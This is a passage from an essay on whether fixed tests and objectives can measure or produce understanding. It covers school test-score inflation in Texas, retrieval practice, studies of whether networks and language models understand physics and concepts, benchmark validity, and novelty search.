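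### High-stakes tests in schools

The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law, and schools have become the standard example. Daniel Koretz and others documented inflated test scores in several places. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) then examined Texas, where the gains were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle".

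Texas pupils had to pass the state's tests to graduate from high school, and the scores also affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Klein and colleagues compared scores on the state tests with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes with nothing at stake. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores improved by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on the NAEP. The gap between black and white pupils shrank on the state test and grew slightly on the NAEP.

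The researchers gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test was almost unrelated to its average on the other mathematics test (a correlation of 0.02). The schools weren't representative, and the two mathematics tests were moderately correlated among individual pupils (0.46). Even so, the state's scores would have been a poor guide to which of those schools taught mathematics well.

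Klein and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but they thought narrow test preparation was plausible, since Texas published its questions every year and the next year's looked much the same. Haney describes a starker divergence in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*. Between 1994 and 1997, the percentage of pupils passing all three of the state's exit tests rose by 20 percent, while the pass rate on a college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 percent. A change in who took the readiness test could account for some of that fall.

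The pupils did learn something. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that another team at RAND had just praised Texas's progress on the NAEP. In Klein's own figures, fourth graders' NAEP mathematics scores rose more in Texas than in the country as a whole.

National evidence shows a similar pattern. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 made every state test its pupils regularly and hold schools accountable for the results. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) used states that already had such a system as a comparison group, because the law changed less for them. It examined whether NAEP scores in the other states rose further above their earlier trend than scores in the comparison group did. By 2007, the law had raised fourth graders' mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations. Eighth graders, especially low achievers, also made some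 gains in mathematics, but reading scores did not improve in either grade. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) later found that the mathematics gains were concentrated among younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones.

High stakes can therefore raise real skill and inflate the official score at the same time. Only an independent test can show how much of the gain is real, so Klein and colleagues recommended "audit testing", occasionally using an outside test to check the official one. None of these studies measured creativity, so Deutsch could accept the gains and still think that the harm to the children outweighed them.

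### Being tested as a way to learn

Testing can also help people learn directly, because recalling something makes it easier to recall later. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages and then reread them or write down what they remembered. Those who reread did better on a test five minutes later. But after a week, students who had read the passage once and recalled it three times remembered 61 percent of it, while those who had read it four times remembered 40 percent.

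Rereading is an easy method to beat, though, so in 2011 Karpicke and Janell Blunt compared recall with a more demanding one. Some of their 80 students drew a concept map, a diagram linking the ideas in a science text, while others recalled the text, reread it and recalled it again. A week later, all the students answered questions, some of which required connecting several ideas. The recall group scored 67 percent and the mapping group 45 percent, a large difference (d = 1.50). In a second experiment, 101 of 120 students did better on the text they had practised recalling, and recall produced higher scores even when the final test was to draw a concept map.

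Mayrhofer, Kuhbandner and Frischholz (2023), in *Re-examining the testing effect as a learning strategy*, noticed that the original comparison was flawed because the recall group had spent an extra five minutes memorizing the text between its two attempts, while the mapping group had no such period. They repeated the comparison in a preregistered experiment with 230 people, and the recall group again scored higher on questions about facts stated in the text, with 73 percent against the mapping group's 59. Another mapping group, which also got five minutes to memorize its maps, scored 70 percent, and the remaining difference between it and the recall group could easily have been due to chance.

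The recall group did slightly worse than the mapping groups on questions requiring inference (71 percent against 78). There were only two such questions, so this is weak evidence, but it casts doubt on the earlier claim that recall is better for understanding. Mayrhofer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of classroom studies that found almost no advantage for recall over other active methods (0.095). Karpicke's later position is also more modest. In *Comparing and Combining Retrieval Practice and Concept Mapping*, O'Day and Karpicke (2021) write that recall can help "as much as or more than" making concept maps.

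Testing did about as well as the best alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is generally counterproductive in education. A defender of Deutsch can rightly reply that remembering facts from a text about sea otters, as in Mayrhofer's experiment, is not the same as creating an explanation. But pupils need to know the existing explanations to improve on them.

### Information and control

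Deci and Ryan's explanation of the reward results, cognitive evaluation theory, holds that people need to feel competent and to feel that they are acting by choice. People can learn from a reward or test how well they are doing, which supports their interest if they still feel free. But a reward or test can also pressure them to do what someone else wants, which undermines their interest. In five experiments that varied how the experimenter delivered praise, informative praise increased intrinsic motivation by 0.66 and controlling praise reduced it by 0.44. Five experiments aren't many, but the theory also explains why unexpected rewards do no harm, since nobody can work for a reward they don't know about.

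This distinction differs from the one between steering and verifying. A pupil who uses a practice test to decide what to study next is using it to steer, but the pupil is in control. An examination that decides whether someone graduates may be used only to verify and still put them under great pressure.

Even a test that only gives information can discourage people who do badly. The largest harm in the 1999 meta-analysis (−0.88) came from six studies in which at least some participants got less than the maximum reward, as is usual with performance rewards in real life. The comparison groups in those studies received no feedback, so the harm could have come from the reward or from learning that one had done badly. In three other studies, the comparison group got the same negative feedback without a reward, and the reward made almost no difference (−0.03). Three studies are too few to settle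 the matter, but they suggest that learning one has done badly may be more discouraging than the reward itself.

Rewards may also help at one stage and hurt at another. Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, argue that an outside reward can get someone started on a subject, after which learning becomes rewarding in itself. Outside rewards that continue past that point may interfere. They propose this in a narrative review and call for more research. If they are right, it matters when a teacher stops giving rewards, as well as whether the teacher gives them.

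### From pupils to trained networks

The numerical reward in reinforcement learning is very different from a prize or a grade. Nobody has established that a trained network has anything like interest in a task, so there may be nothing for the reward to undermine. Networks also don't show the characteristic human result, in which people who were paid to solve puzzles tend to do fewer once the pay stops. A network keeps behaving as it was trained to after the rewards end, because its connections no longer change.

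The benefit of recall doesn't automatically carry over to networks either. A person's memory changes with each attempt to remember something, but a network's connections stay the same however many questions it answers, unless a developer trains it on the results. In that respect, a test used only for verification is less intrusive for a network than for a child.

The Texas case is a much better guide. Scores can rise faster than skills even when motivation doesn't fall, as long as the questions are predictable and the learner gets better at whatever it practises. Both conditions often hold when a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble its benchmark. The same remedy applies to schools and models, since an independent test can expose inflated scores in either.

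Deutsch's comparison, however, is with an AGI, and he thinks that all thinkers create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Even if he is right, an AGI needn't have the human needs on which Deci and Ryan base their explanation. The Decoder reports Deutsch's view that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", so he could answer that an AGI must also have motivations and that outside rewards might crowd them out. In that case, the human evidence would be a reason not to make everything in an AGI's life depend on its scores, but not a reason to stop testing it.

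These experiments are a poor guide to whether rewards could help produce an AGI, because every participant could already think before anyone offered them money or a grade.

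## Explanatory understanding and how a system can pass without it

When a pupil passes a well-made exam, the examiner usually infers that the pupil understands some of the subject. Deutsch doubts that this inference works for chatbots. Whether he is right depends on what understanding is and whether a test can distinguish it from easier ways of getting the answers.

### Explanation, prediction and recall

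Explanatory understanding means having an explanation of why something is true, and being able to criticise that explanation, improve it and apply it to new cases. For example, someone who relies on recall can repeat that the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. Someone with an almanac can predict the length of every day next year in London without knowing why the lengths vary. Someone who understands the seasons can work out, without being told, that Australia has its summer in December and that a planet with an upright axis and a circular orbit would have no seasons.

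Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that if its details are changed, it no longer accounts for what it was supposed to explain. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld, but other gods with other motives would account for winter just as well. If the angle of the Earth's tilt is changed, however, the day lengths come out wrong all over the world. Accuracy alone isn't enough on this view, since an almanac can be perfectly accurate without explaining anything.

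The philosopher of science Michael Strevens argued in 2013 that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically when they grasp a correct explanation of it. Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), requires an explanation based on a theory that is intelligible to the person using it, so that they can see roughly what would follow from it without an exact calculation. Strevens's requirement that the explanation be correct causes some trouble, because Newton's theory of gravity is strictly speaking false, yet it would be odd to say that Newton didn't understand why planets orbit the Sun. Strevens can reply that the parts of the theory that matter for orbits are close enough to correct. De Regt's account is also more useful to an examiner, who can ask a candidate to work out roughly what follows from a theory without calculating it exactly.

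Neither account settles whether performing well is enough for understanding. A critic can always ask whether a machine that gives all the right answers understands anything.

### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known argument that right answers are not enough for intelligence is from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly in conversation, whatever the other party says. He imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side's remarks make sense. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats the search after each reply, using everything typed so far. The machine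 would pass any one-hour Turing test, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

The list would be far too long to store. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 100-word exchange could go 10,000^100, or 10^400, ways. Most of these are gibberish, but if only one in 10^100 made sense, 10^300 would remain, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Block considers a similar estimate for an hour-long conversation. If there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and the conversation has 100 sentences, the total is 10^1500. He suggests ways to shorten the list, such as using Basic English, which has 850 words, and storing only one reply to each possible remark. If the judge contributes half the words in the 100-word exchange, these two changes reduce 10^400 to about 10^146, which is still too many.

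So no physically possible system could pass an open conversation in this way, and many people take that as a sufficient reply. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If one can coherently describe something that has the capacity and lacks the intelligence, the two are different things. This seems right, and it defeats the definition. (He also suggests that matter might turn out to be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit inside a head. That is harder to take seriously.)

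An examiner, though, needs evidence rather than a definition, so the size of the table matters a great deal. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 10^13 tokens, which could cover only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible exchanges. If such a model replies sensibly in long exchanges that nobody foresaw, it must be doing something other than looking them up in a list. It could still be relying on simple tricks. Block proposes a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with the methods of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and returning a stock response. When people set out to probe that program, it fooled them only briefly.

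Block's argument is much stronger against a fixed test than against a conversation. A system could pass a published benchmark of 1,000 questions with a table of 1,000 entries, which would fit on any phone. The table has to be enormous only when the questions are unpredictable.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The lookup table supports this but doesn't settle which ways of producing behaviour count as intelligent. Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and so replies exactly as that person would. He thinks this computer isn't intelligent either. Deutsch can't agree, because his argument that AGI is possible depends on a computer being able to think by emulating a brain.

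### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Real networks fall somewhere between a lookup table and a physicist. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out where, using planetary orbits because people could predict them well before they could explain them. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions, and Newton later explained the ellipses with gravity, which also governs many other things.

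The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with 109 million adjustable connections to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the data.

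Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers next trained the network a little further to output this force, giving it the true value at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed little more than that, but this network's predictions of the force were poor.

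They repeated the exercise with about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's answers followed. Five different samples gave five different formulas, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance at all. The task was feasible, since a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples.

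Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor, even though any of these models could have stated Newton's law. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned forces, so the models first had to guess what the quantity was, which is harder than applying a law they had been told to apply.

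The same researchers offer a plausible explanation of how a system can predict well and still fail in these ways. They trained networks on records of the board game Othello until more than 99 percent of the predicted moves were legal. When a network had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the legal moves on that board were often the same as on the real one. The network had learned only as much about the board as its training rewarded, which fits Deutsch's suspicion of fixed goals quite well. However, a transformer pretrained on moves could learn to judge which colour had more pieces with 96 percent accuracy, against 75 percent for one without the pretraining, so much of what it had learned did carry over to a task outside its pretraining.

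Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate, and varied how many past positions the network received. They then checked whether they could read particular quantities from its internal activity.

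With 100 past positions, they could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read off the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. So the same kind of network can learn something like Kepler's model or something like Newton's, depending on how many past positions it is given.

The Newton version predicted orbits less accurately than the networks that were given more of the past, so a developer choosing between them by prediction score would have discarded the one that had learned the force. The result is also weaker than it sounds. The sun's mass never varied, and a network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing the planet's acceleration, which in this set-up amounts to the force. The researchers had supplied the crucial idea that only the immediate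 past matters. They also looked for the force inside the network, which doesn't show whether the network could use it on a new task.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Orbit networks don't produce language, so nobody can ask them for an explanation. Language models readily explain concepts, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could also use the concepts they explained.

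The researchers start from human exams, which can cover only a tiny part of a subject but work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a rule f that sorts every relevant statement or example into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct rule. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human whose f agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. If a model's f agrees with f* on the keystone but differs elsewhere, the model has "potemkin" understanding, named after the sham villages of Russian legend. Human exams are therefore a reliable test of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

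The experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by judging whether examples were genuine, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme, and acknowledged when asked that it didn't rhyme.

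The published failure rate for recognising examples is higher, at 0.55, but the researchers doubled the error rate on that task so that pure guessing would score 1. The models were wrong about 28 percent of the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doubling inflates the numbers and that people can often define things they can't apply. The second point is surely true, since many people could define iambic pentameter but not write a line of it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to this kind of worry with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but giving people the same tasks would have been more convincing.

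A further test asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say which it was. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted their first answer about 30 percent of the time. A mistaken but consistent idea of the concept would not easily explain this. For OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained to reason at length before answering, the figure was about 2 percent. But more reasoning didn't help on every task. DeepSeek-R1 got 52 percent of the editing tasks wrong, as high an error rate as any model in the study.

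All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published results from the same tests on 2026 models. The best systems are now far ahead of the ones tested, so the failure rates may be much lower today. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between questions about what a character in a story knows and questions that require applying that knowledge. A model might say correctly that a shopper can't know that the crisps in a sealed tin have gone mouldy, and then predict that she will complain instead of paying. On one benchmark, accuracy was between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions. Better prompts and worked examples closed part of the gap, so some of the failures came from models not using an ability they had.

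### Construct validity

A test that treats a correct definition as proof of understanding has poor construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Understanding is also such a property.

In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her colleagues published an influential statement of the problem in AI, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Raji and her colleagues argued that researchers were treating benchmarks as if they were similarly complete, using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to represent vision in general, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, to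 represent language understanding. Each was a collection that somebody had assembled for particular reasons, and a high score on it didn't justify a claim about the general ability.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how far benchmark designers had taken this to heart. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and ended up with 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, which 29 experts then reviewed. The main counts were:

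- 78.2 percent defined the property they were meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, which leaves about two in five benchmarks with a widely agreed definition.
- 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

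These figures involve a lot of judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. But the errors would have to be very large to change the overall impression.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how an exam that is valid for people can be invalid for machines. AIME is an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with large, awkward numbers. This hardly matters for human contestants, since anyone who can solve such problems can also use a calculator.

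An invalid test can also fail a system that has the ability being tested. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts audit six physics benchmarks, and all six had flaws, including wrong reference solutions and problems with missing assumptions. On every benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol answered more than 90 percent of the corrected problems correctly at least once in four attempts. The published scores had made current models look substantially worse at physics than they were. But when the researchers set AI agents to work on open problems in theoretical physics, they made considerably less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics. Even a corrected score on textbook-style problems is therefore weak evidence of research ability.

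### What the failures count against

Fixed external tests detected the absence of understanding in these studies, which counts against the sceptical conclusion that such tests can't detect understanding. Vafa and colleagues compared the network's forces with values calculated from Newton's law, a criterion as fixed as any in this field. Mancoridis and colleagues used expert labels and published scoring rules. In each case the researchers needed a second test to show that passing the first didn't guarantee passing others.

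The sceptic can answer that the new test will fail as the old one did. Once developers know that models should be able to use the concepts they define, they can train models to classify and edit haikus until the gap disappears from the benchmark, and nobody will know whether it remains elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues have some evidence for this serious worry. When they made the keystone harder to pass by also requiring correct answers to classification questions, the models that passed were only modestly better at answering further questions about the same concept.

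But the worry is about using a test to steer development. It doesn't show that an unfamiliar test is uninformative the first time. The orbit experiment was revealing because the network had trained on positions and the researchers tested it on forces. They had a specific conjecture about how it might be succeeding without Newton's law, so they chose a task on which it would perform differently depending on whether it used the law.

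The evidence is therefore a strong reason not to infer a broad ability from one narrow test, especially one that resembles what the model was trained on, but a much weaker reason to reject testing altogether. It also gives some reason to doubt that a failed test shows a missing ability. The language models in the orbit experiment may have failed because nobody told them what the numbers were, and the physics models may have failed because the answer key was wrong.

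### Four kinds of test on one circuit

If one kind of question is too narrow, evaluators can ask several kinds. In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson propose four signs that a system understands a phenomenon: it can predict the phenomenon, achieve goals with it, explain it and re-create it. They consider prediction alone the least thorough test and think each of the other three improves the evaluation.

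The example is an adder, a small electronic circuit that computers use for arithmetic. It adds three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and outputs the sum as two binary digits (00, 01, 10 or 11). Signals take time to pass through the circuit.

Prediction is the easiest test to pass without understanding. If we ignore the delays, the circuit has only eight possible inputs, so Block's machine would need a table with eight rows. Bieger and Thórisson make the test harder by asking for predictions in other directions, such as from output to input. If the output is 11, all three inputs must have been 1. If it is 10, two of them were 1, but the output doesn't determine which two, and a system that understands the circuit should recognize this. They also recommend testing small parts of the circuit separately, because a wrong answer about the whole doesn't show which part the system has misunderstood.

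To test goal achievement, the examiner might ask the system to make the last digit of the output 1 by a set time. The system controls A and B but can only observe C. If C is 0, exactly one of A and B must be 1, and if C is 1, A and B must be equal. Because of the delays, the system has to set A and B early enough for the signals to arrive together. A table could in principle cover this too, but it would need an entry for every combination of inputs and times, and it would no longer work if the examiner changed a delay.

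Asking for an explanation may be one of the weakest tests of a language model's explanatory understanding, though it seems the most direct, because textbooks are full of explanations of adders and the model has probably read many of them. The Potemkin results are a reason to worry about this. When Bieger and Thórisson wrote in 2017, ranking explanation well above prediction was reasonable because few systems could produce a coherent paragraph. Today an examiner would do better to ask for an explanation and then test whether the system can use it.

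They use "re-creation" to mean producing a model of the whole thing that leaves no aspect of it unexplained. For the adder, the system could receive a box of simple components and have to design a working circuit. Textbooks contain the standard design too, so a good follow-up is to alter it and ask which sums will now be wrong. For example, one component of the adder, called an XOR gate, outputs 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. If it is replaced with an OR gate, which also outputs 1 when both are 1, the sum will be wrong in the two cases where A and B are both 1, and only its last digit will change.

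This question comes close to testing what Deutsch means by "hard to vary", because the answer depends on what a particular detail of the explanation does. It also fits de Regt's account, since someone who understands the circuit can see the answer without going through all eight cases. The question works as a fixed external test because the examiner can write down the answer in advance and a program can mark responses against it. There are thousands of similar alterations, so a candidate can't easily prepare for all of them.

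The examiner could write this test only because people already understand adders. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method, which can check a network only against a theory that somebody has specified. Tests of this kind can therefore show whether a system understands an explanation that people already have. Nobody can yet explain dark matter, so an examiner could not write a comparable test for it.

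## Whether a fixed goal misleads a search for new ideas

A developer without an answer key for dark matter could still reward a program for fitting the astronomical evidence more closely, and hope that it finds an explanation. This works only if a higher score usually means that the program is closer to an explanation. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary algorithms, argue that this becomes less likely as the goal becomes more ambitious. If they are right, Deutsch's suspicion of fixed objectives applies to any ambitious search, whether or not it is meant to produce a person.

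### A maze with its exit behind a wall

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze. The exit is ten metres north of the start, just behind a wall, and the only way round the wall begins by going south. A developer scores each robot by how close it is to the exit when its time runs out. A robot that drives north until it hits the wall finishes one metre from the exit. A robot that has learned the first half of the way round finishes fifteen metres away. If the developer bases each new generation on the highest scorers, he keeps the robots that get stuck at the wall and discards the ones that had begun to solve the maze.

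An objective like this is deceptive because the steps that lead to the goal score worse than steps that lead nowhere. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare such an objective to a Chinese finger trap. People escape the trap by pushing their fingers together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

The measure of progress is more at fault than the goal. If the developer measured distance along the maze's corridors instead of in a straight line, every step of the right route would raise the score. But the developer would have to know the route already to write that rule. The usual remedy, a series of easier tasks that build up to the hard one, has the same drawback, because it requires someone to know the intermediate steps, and nobody knows them for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

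### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is novelty search, which rewards a robot for doing something that earlier robots didn't do. It repeats four steps:

1. Run each robot and describe its behaviour in numbers. In the maze, the description is the position where the robot stopped.
2. Compare the robot with the current population and with an archive of earlier ones. Its novelty score is its mean distance from its k nearest neighbours, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is the robot's behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours' behaviours.
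3. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Breed the next robots from the highest scorers.

Robots that stop at the wall soon have many close neighbours, so they score almost nothing. A robot that gets somewhere new becomes a parent even if it finishes further from the exit. The program checks whether each robot has reached the exit only to determine when to end the search, not to choose parents.

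The experiments bred small neural networks to control simulated robots. The methods differed only in the reward. The table gives the number of runs in which a robot reached the exit.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Choosing parents at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

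In the medium maze, rewarding closeness always worked but took about three times as many attempts as novelty search, an average of 56,334 against 18,274. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing parents at random. (The paper reports three successes for closeness there in one passage and four in a later one.) Novelty search also did better at getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk, which is a less artificial problem.

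Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result shows how badly a goal can mislead a search but not how often this happens. Novelty search also still relies on criteria set in advance. Its designers chose to judge novelty by a robot's final position, which is sensible for a maze and also hints at how to solve it. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places then looked the same.

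### Telling the interesting from the merely new

The bottom row of the table shows novelty search's main weakness. With two outer walls removed, a robot could keep reaching new places by wandering into empty space, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then did not do significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal, and both nearly always failed.

Novelty search can work even with a long description of behaviour. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley also recorded each robot's position 200 times along its route, giving 400 numbers per robot, and novelty search did about as well as before. It runs into trouble when there are endless easy ways to be different. Science is more like the open field than the enclosed maze, since a program could produce a new and worthless theory of dark matter every second, so something has to separate the interesting theories from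 the rest.

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures, and it ran from 2008 to about 2016. A user saw 15 computer-generated pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site bred 15 more from them. Users could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue from it. Users had no common goal, and the best pictures often had unlikely ancestors. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face.

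Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced the people with AI models that can look at pictures. The agents had no set goal either, but the researchers judged the human collection more evocative and more diverse. On one measure of visual variety, the agents in the basic set-up scored 0.614, compared with 0.612 for a random baseline. Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665 but also filled the collection with nondescript, noisy pictures. Removing the goal was therefore not enough to make the agents explore as people did.

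### From pictures to inventions

Stanley and Lehman generalised from this work in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that the stepping stones to a great achievement rarely resemble it, so people who judge every step by that resemblance will discard them. For example, early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the inventors of vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers. Stanley and Lehman advise people to collect interesting discoveries and see where they lead. They accept goals for modest projects, where people already know roughly what the steps are.

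Lehman and Stanley (2011) put the claim cautiously in an earlier paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, writing that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved". That seems right. The stronger claim in the book's title rests mostly on examples chosen in hindsight. People remember the vacuum tube because it led to other inventions, and forget thousands of interesting devices that didn't. There are also famous counterexamples, such as the Moon landing, which came eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal. A defender of the book can answer that engineers had already built large rockets as weapons. But then the advice against fixed goals depends on knowing how many steps remain, which people often find out only by trying.

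### The same picture from two different networks

Picbreeder also let researchers study whether a goal affects a network's internal structure. Each picture on the site comes from a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns that point's colour. The picture therefore shows everything the network does. Each internal unit also produces a picture, so a researcher can see how the network builds up the final image.

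*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, compares the networks behind the skull, butterfly and apple pictures with new networks trained to reproduce the same pictures. The new networks had equivalent layouts but started from random values, and were trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting connections a little at a time to reduce error. They produced nearly identical pictures to the original networks, but in very different ways.

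In the skull network that people had bred, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the layers, and separate units handled features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures were an irregular patchwork and symmetry appeared only in the output. When the researchers varied single connections in the bred network, one changed the width of the mouth and another made the skull wink. Such changes in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers call the orderly structure "unified factored" and the disorderly structure "fractured entangled".

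If this pattern were general, it would strongly support Deutsch's argument. Both networks score perfectly on drawing the skull, but only one would be a good starting point for drawing a different skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have similar flaws, and mention that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right, which could be either because it had a single method of adding or because it had been trained on more kinds of object.

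The direct comparison covers only three pictures, and the two sets of networks differed in much more than whether they had a goal. The bred networks started small and grew, and people who liked symmetry chose their ancestors. The trained networks had to copy a finished picture and were not rewarded for having a tidy internal structure. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge several of these differences and say they are not arguing that Picbreeder's method is superior.

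Three other studies help to separate the possible causes. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley's *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but gave it existing pictures as targets. According to Kumar and colleagues, the algorithm produced networks with more units and connections than the original networks. This suggests that the goal was part of the cause.

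However, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the goal fixed and changed how the network was connected. They preserved a bred network's sparse pattern of connections, reset the other values and trained it by gradient descent, and some symmetrical internal structure appeared. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 connections to 343 and made the remaining network more orderly. Standard methods of cutting a network to the same size didn't have this effect.

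*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, also kept the goal but added a second one. A second network compresses the main network's internal activity, and training penalises the main network when that activity is hard to compress. With this penalty, gradient descent produced a network that drew the butterfly and had much more regular internals. The researchers then tried the method on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. An ordinary network typically needed about 98,000 training steps before it could solve problems it hadn't seen, while the best version with the penalty needed about 8,000.

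Kumar and colleagues had speculated that open-ended search might be a key reason for orderly internals. Sheppard and colleagues now think gradient descent may be enough if the objective also rewards regularity. This is a considerable concession from two leading critics of objectives, though the evidence comes from small networks and nobody in these studies tried the methods on a language model. The skull example still shows that a network can score perfectly with disorderly internals, but it doesn't show that a search has to give up its goal to avoid them.

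### Discoveries made in pursuit of a score

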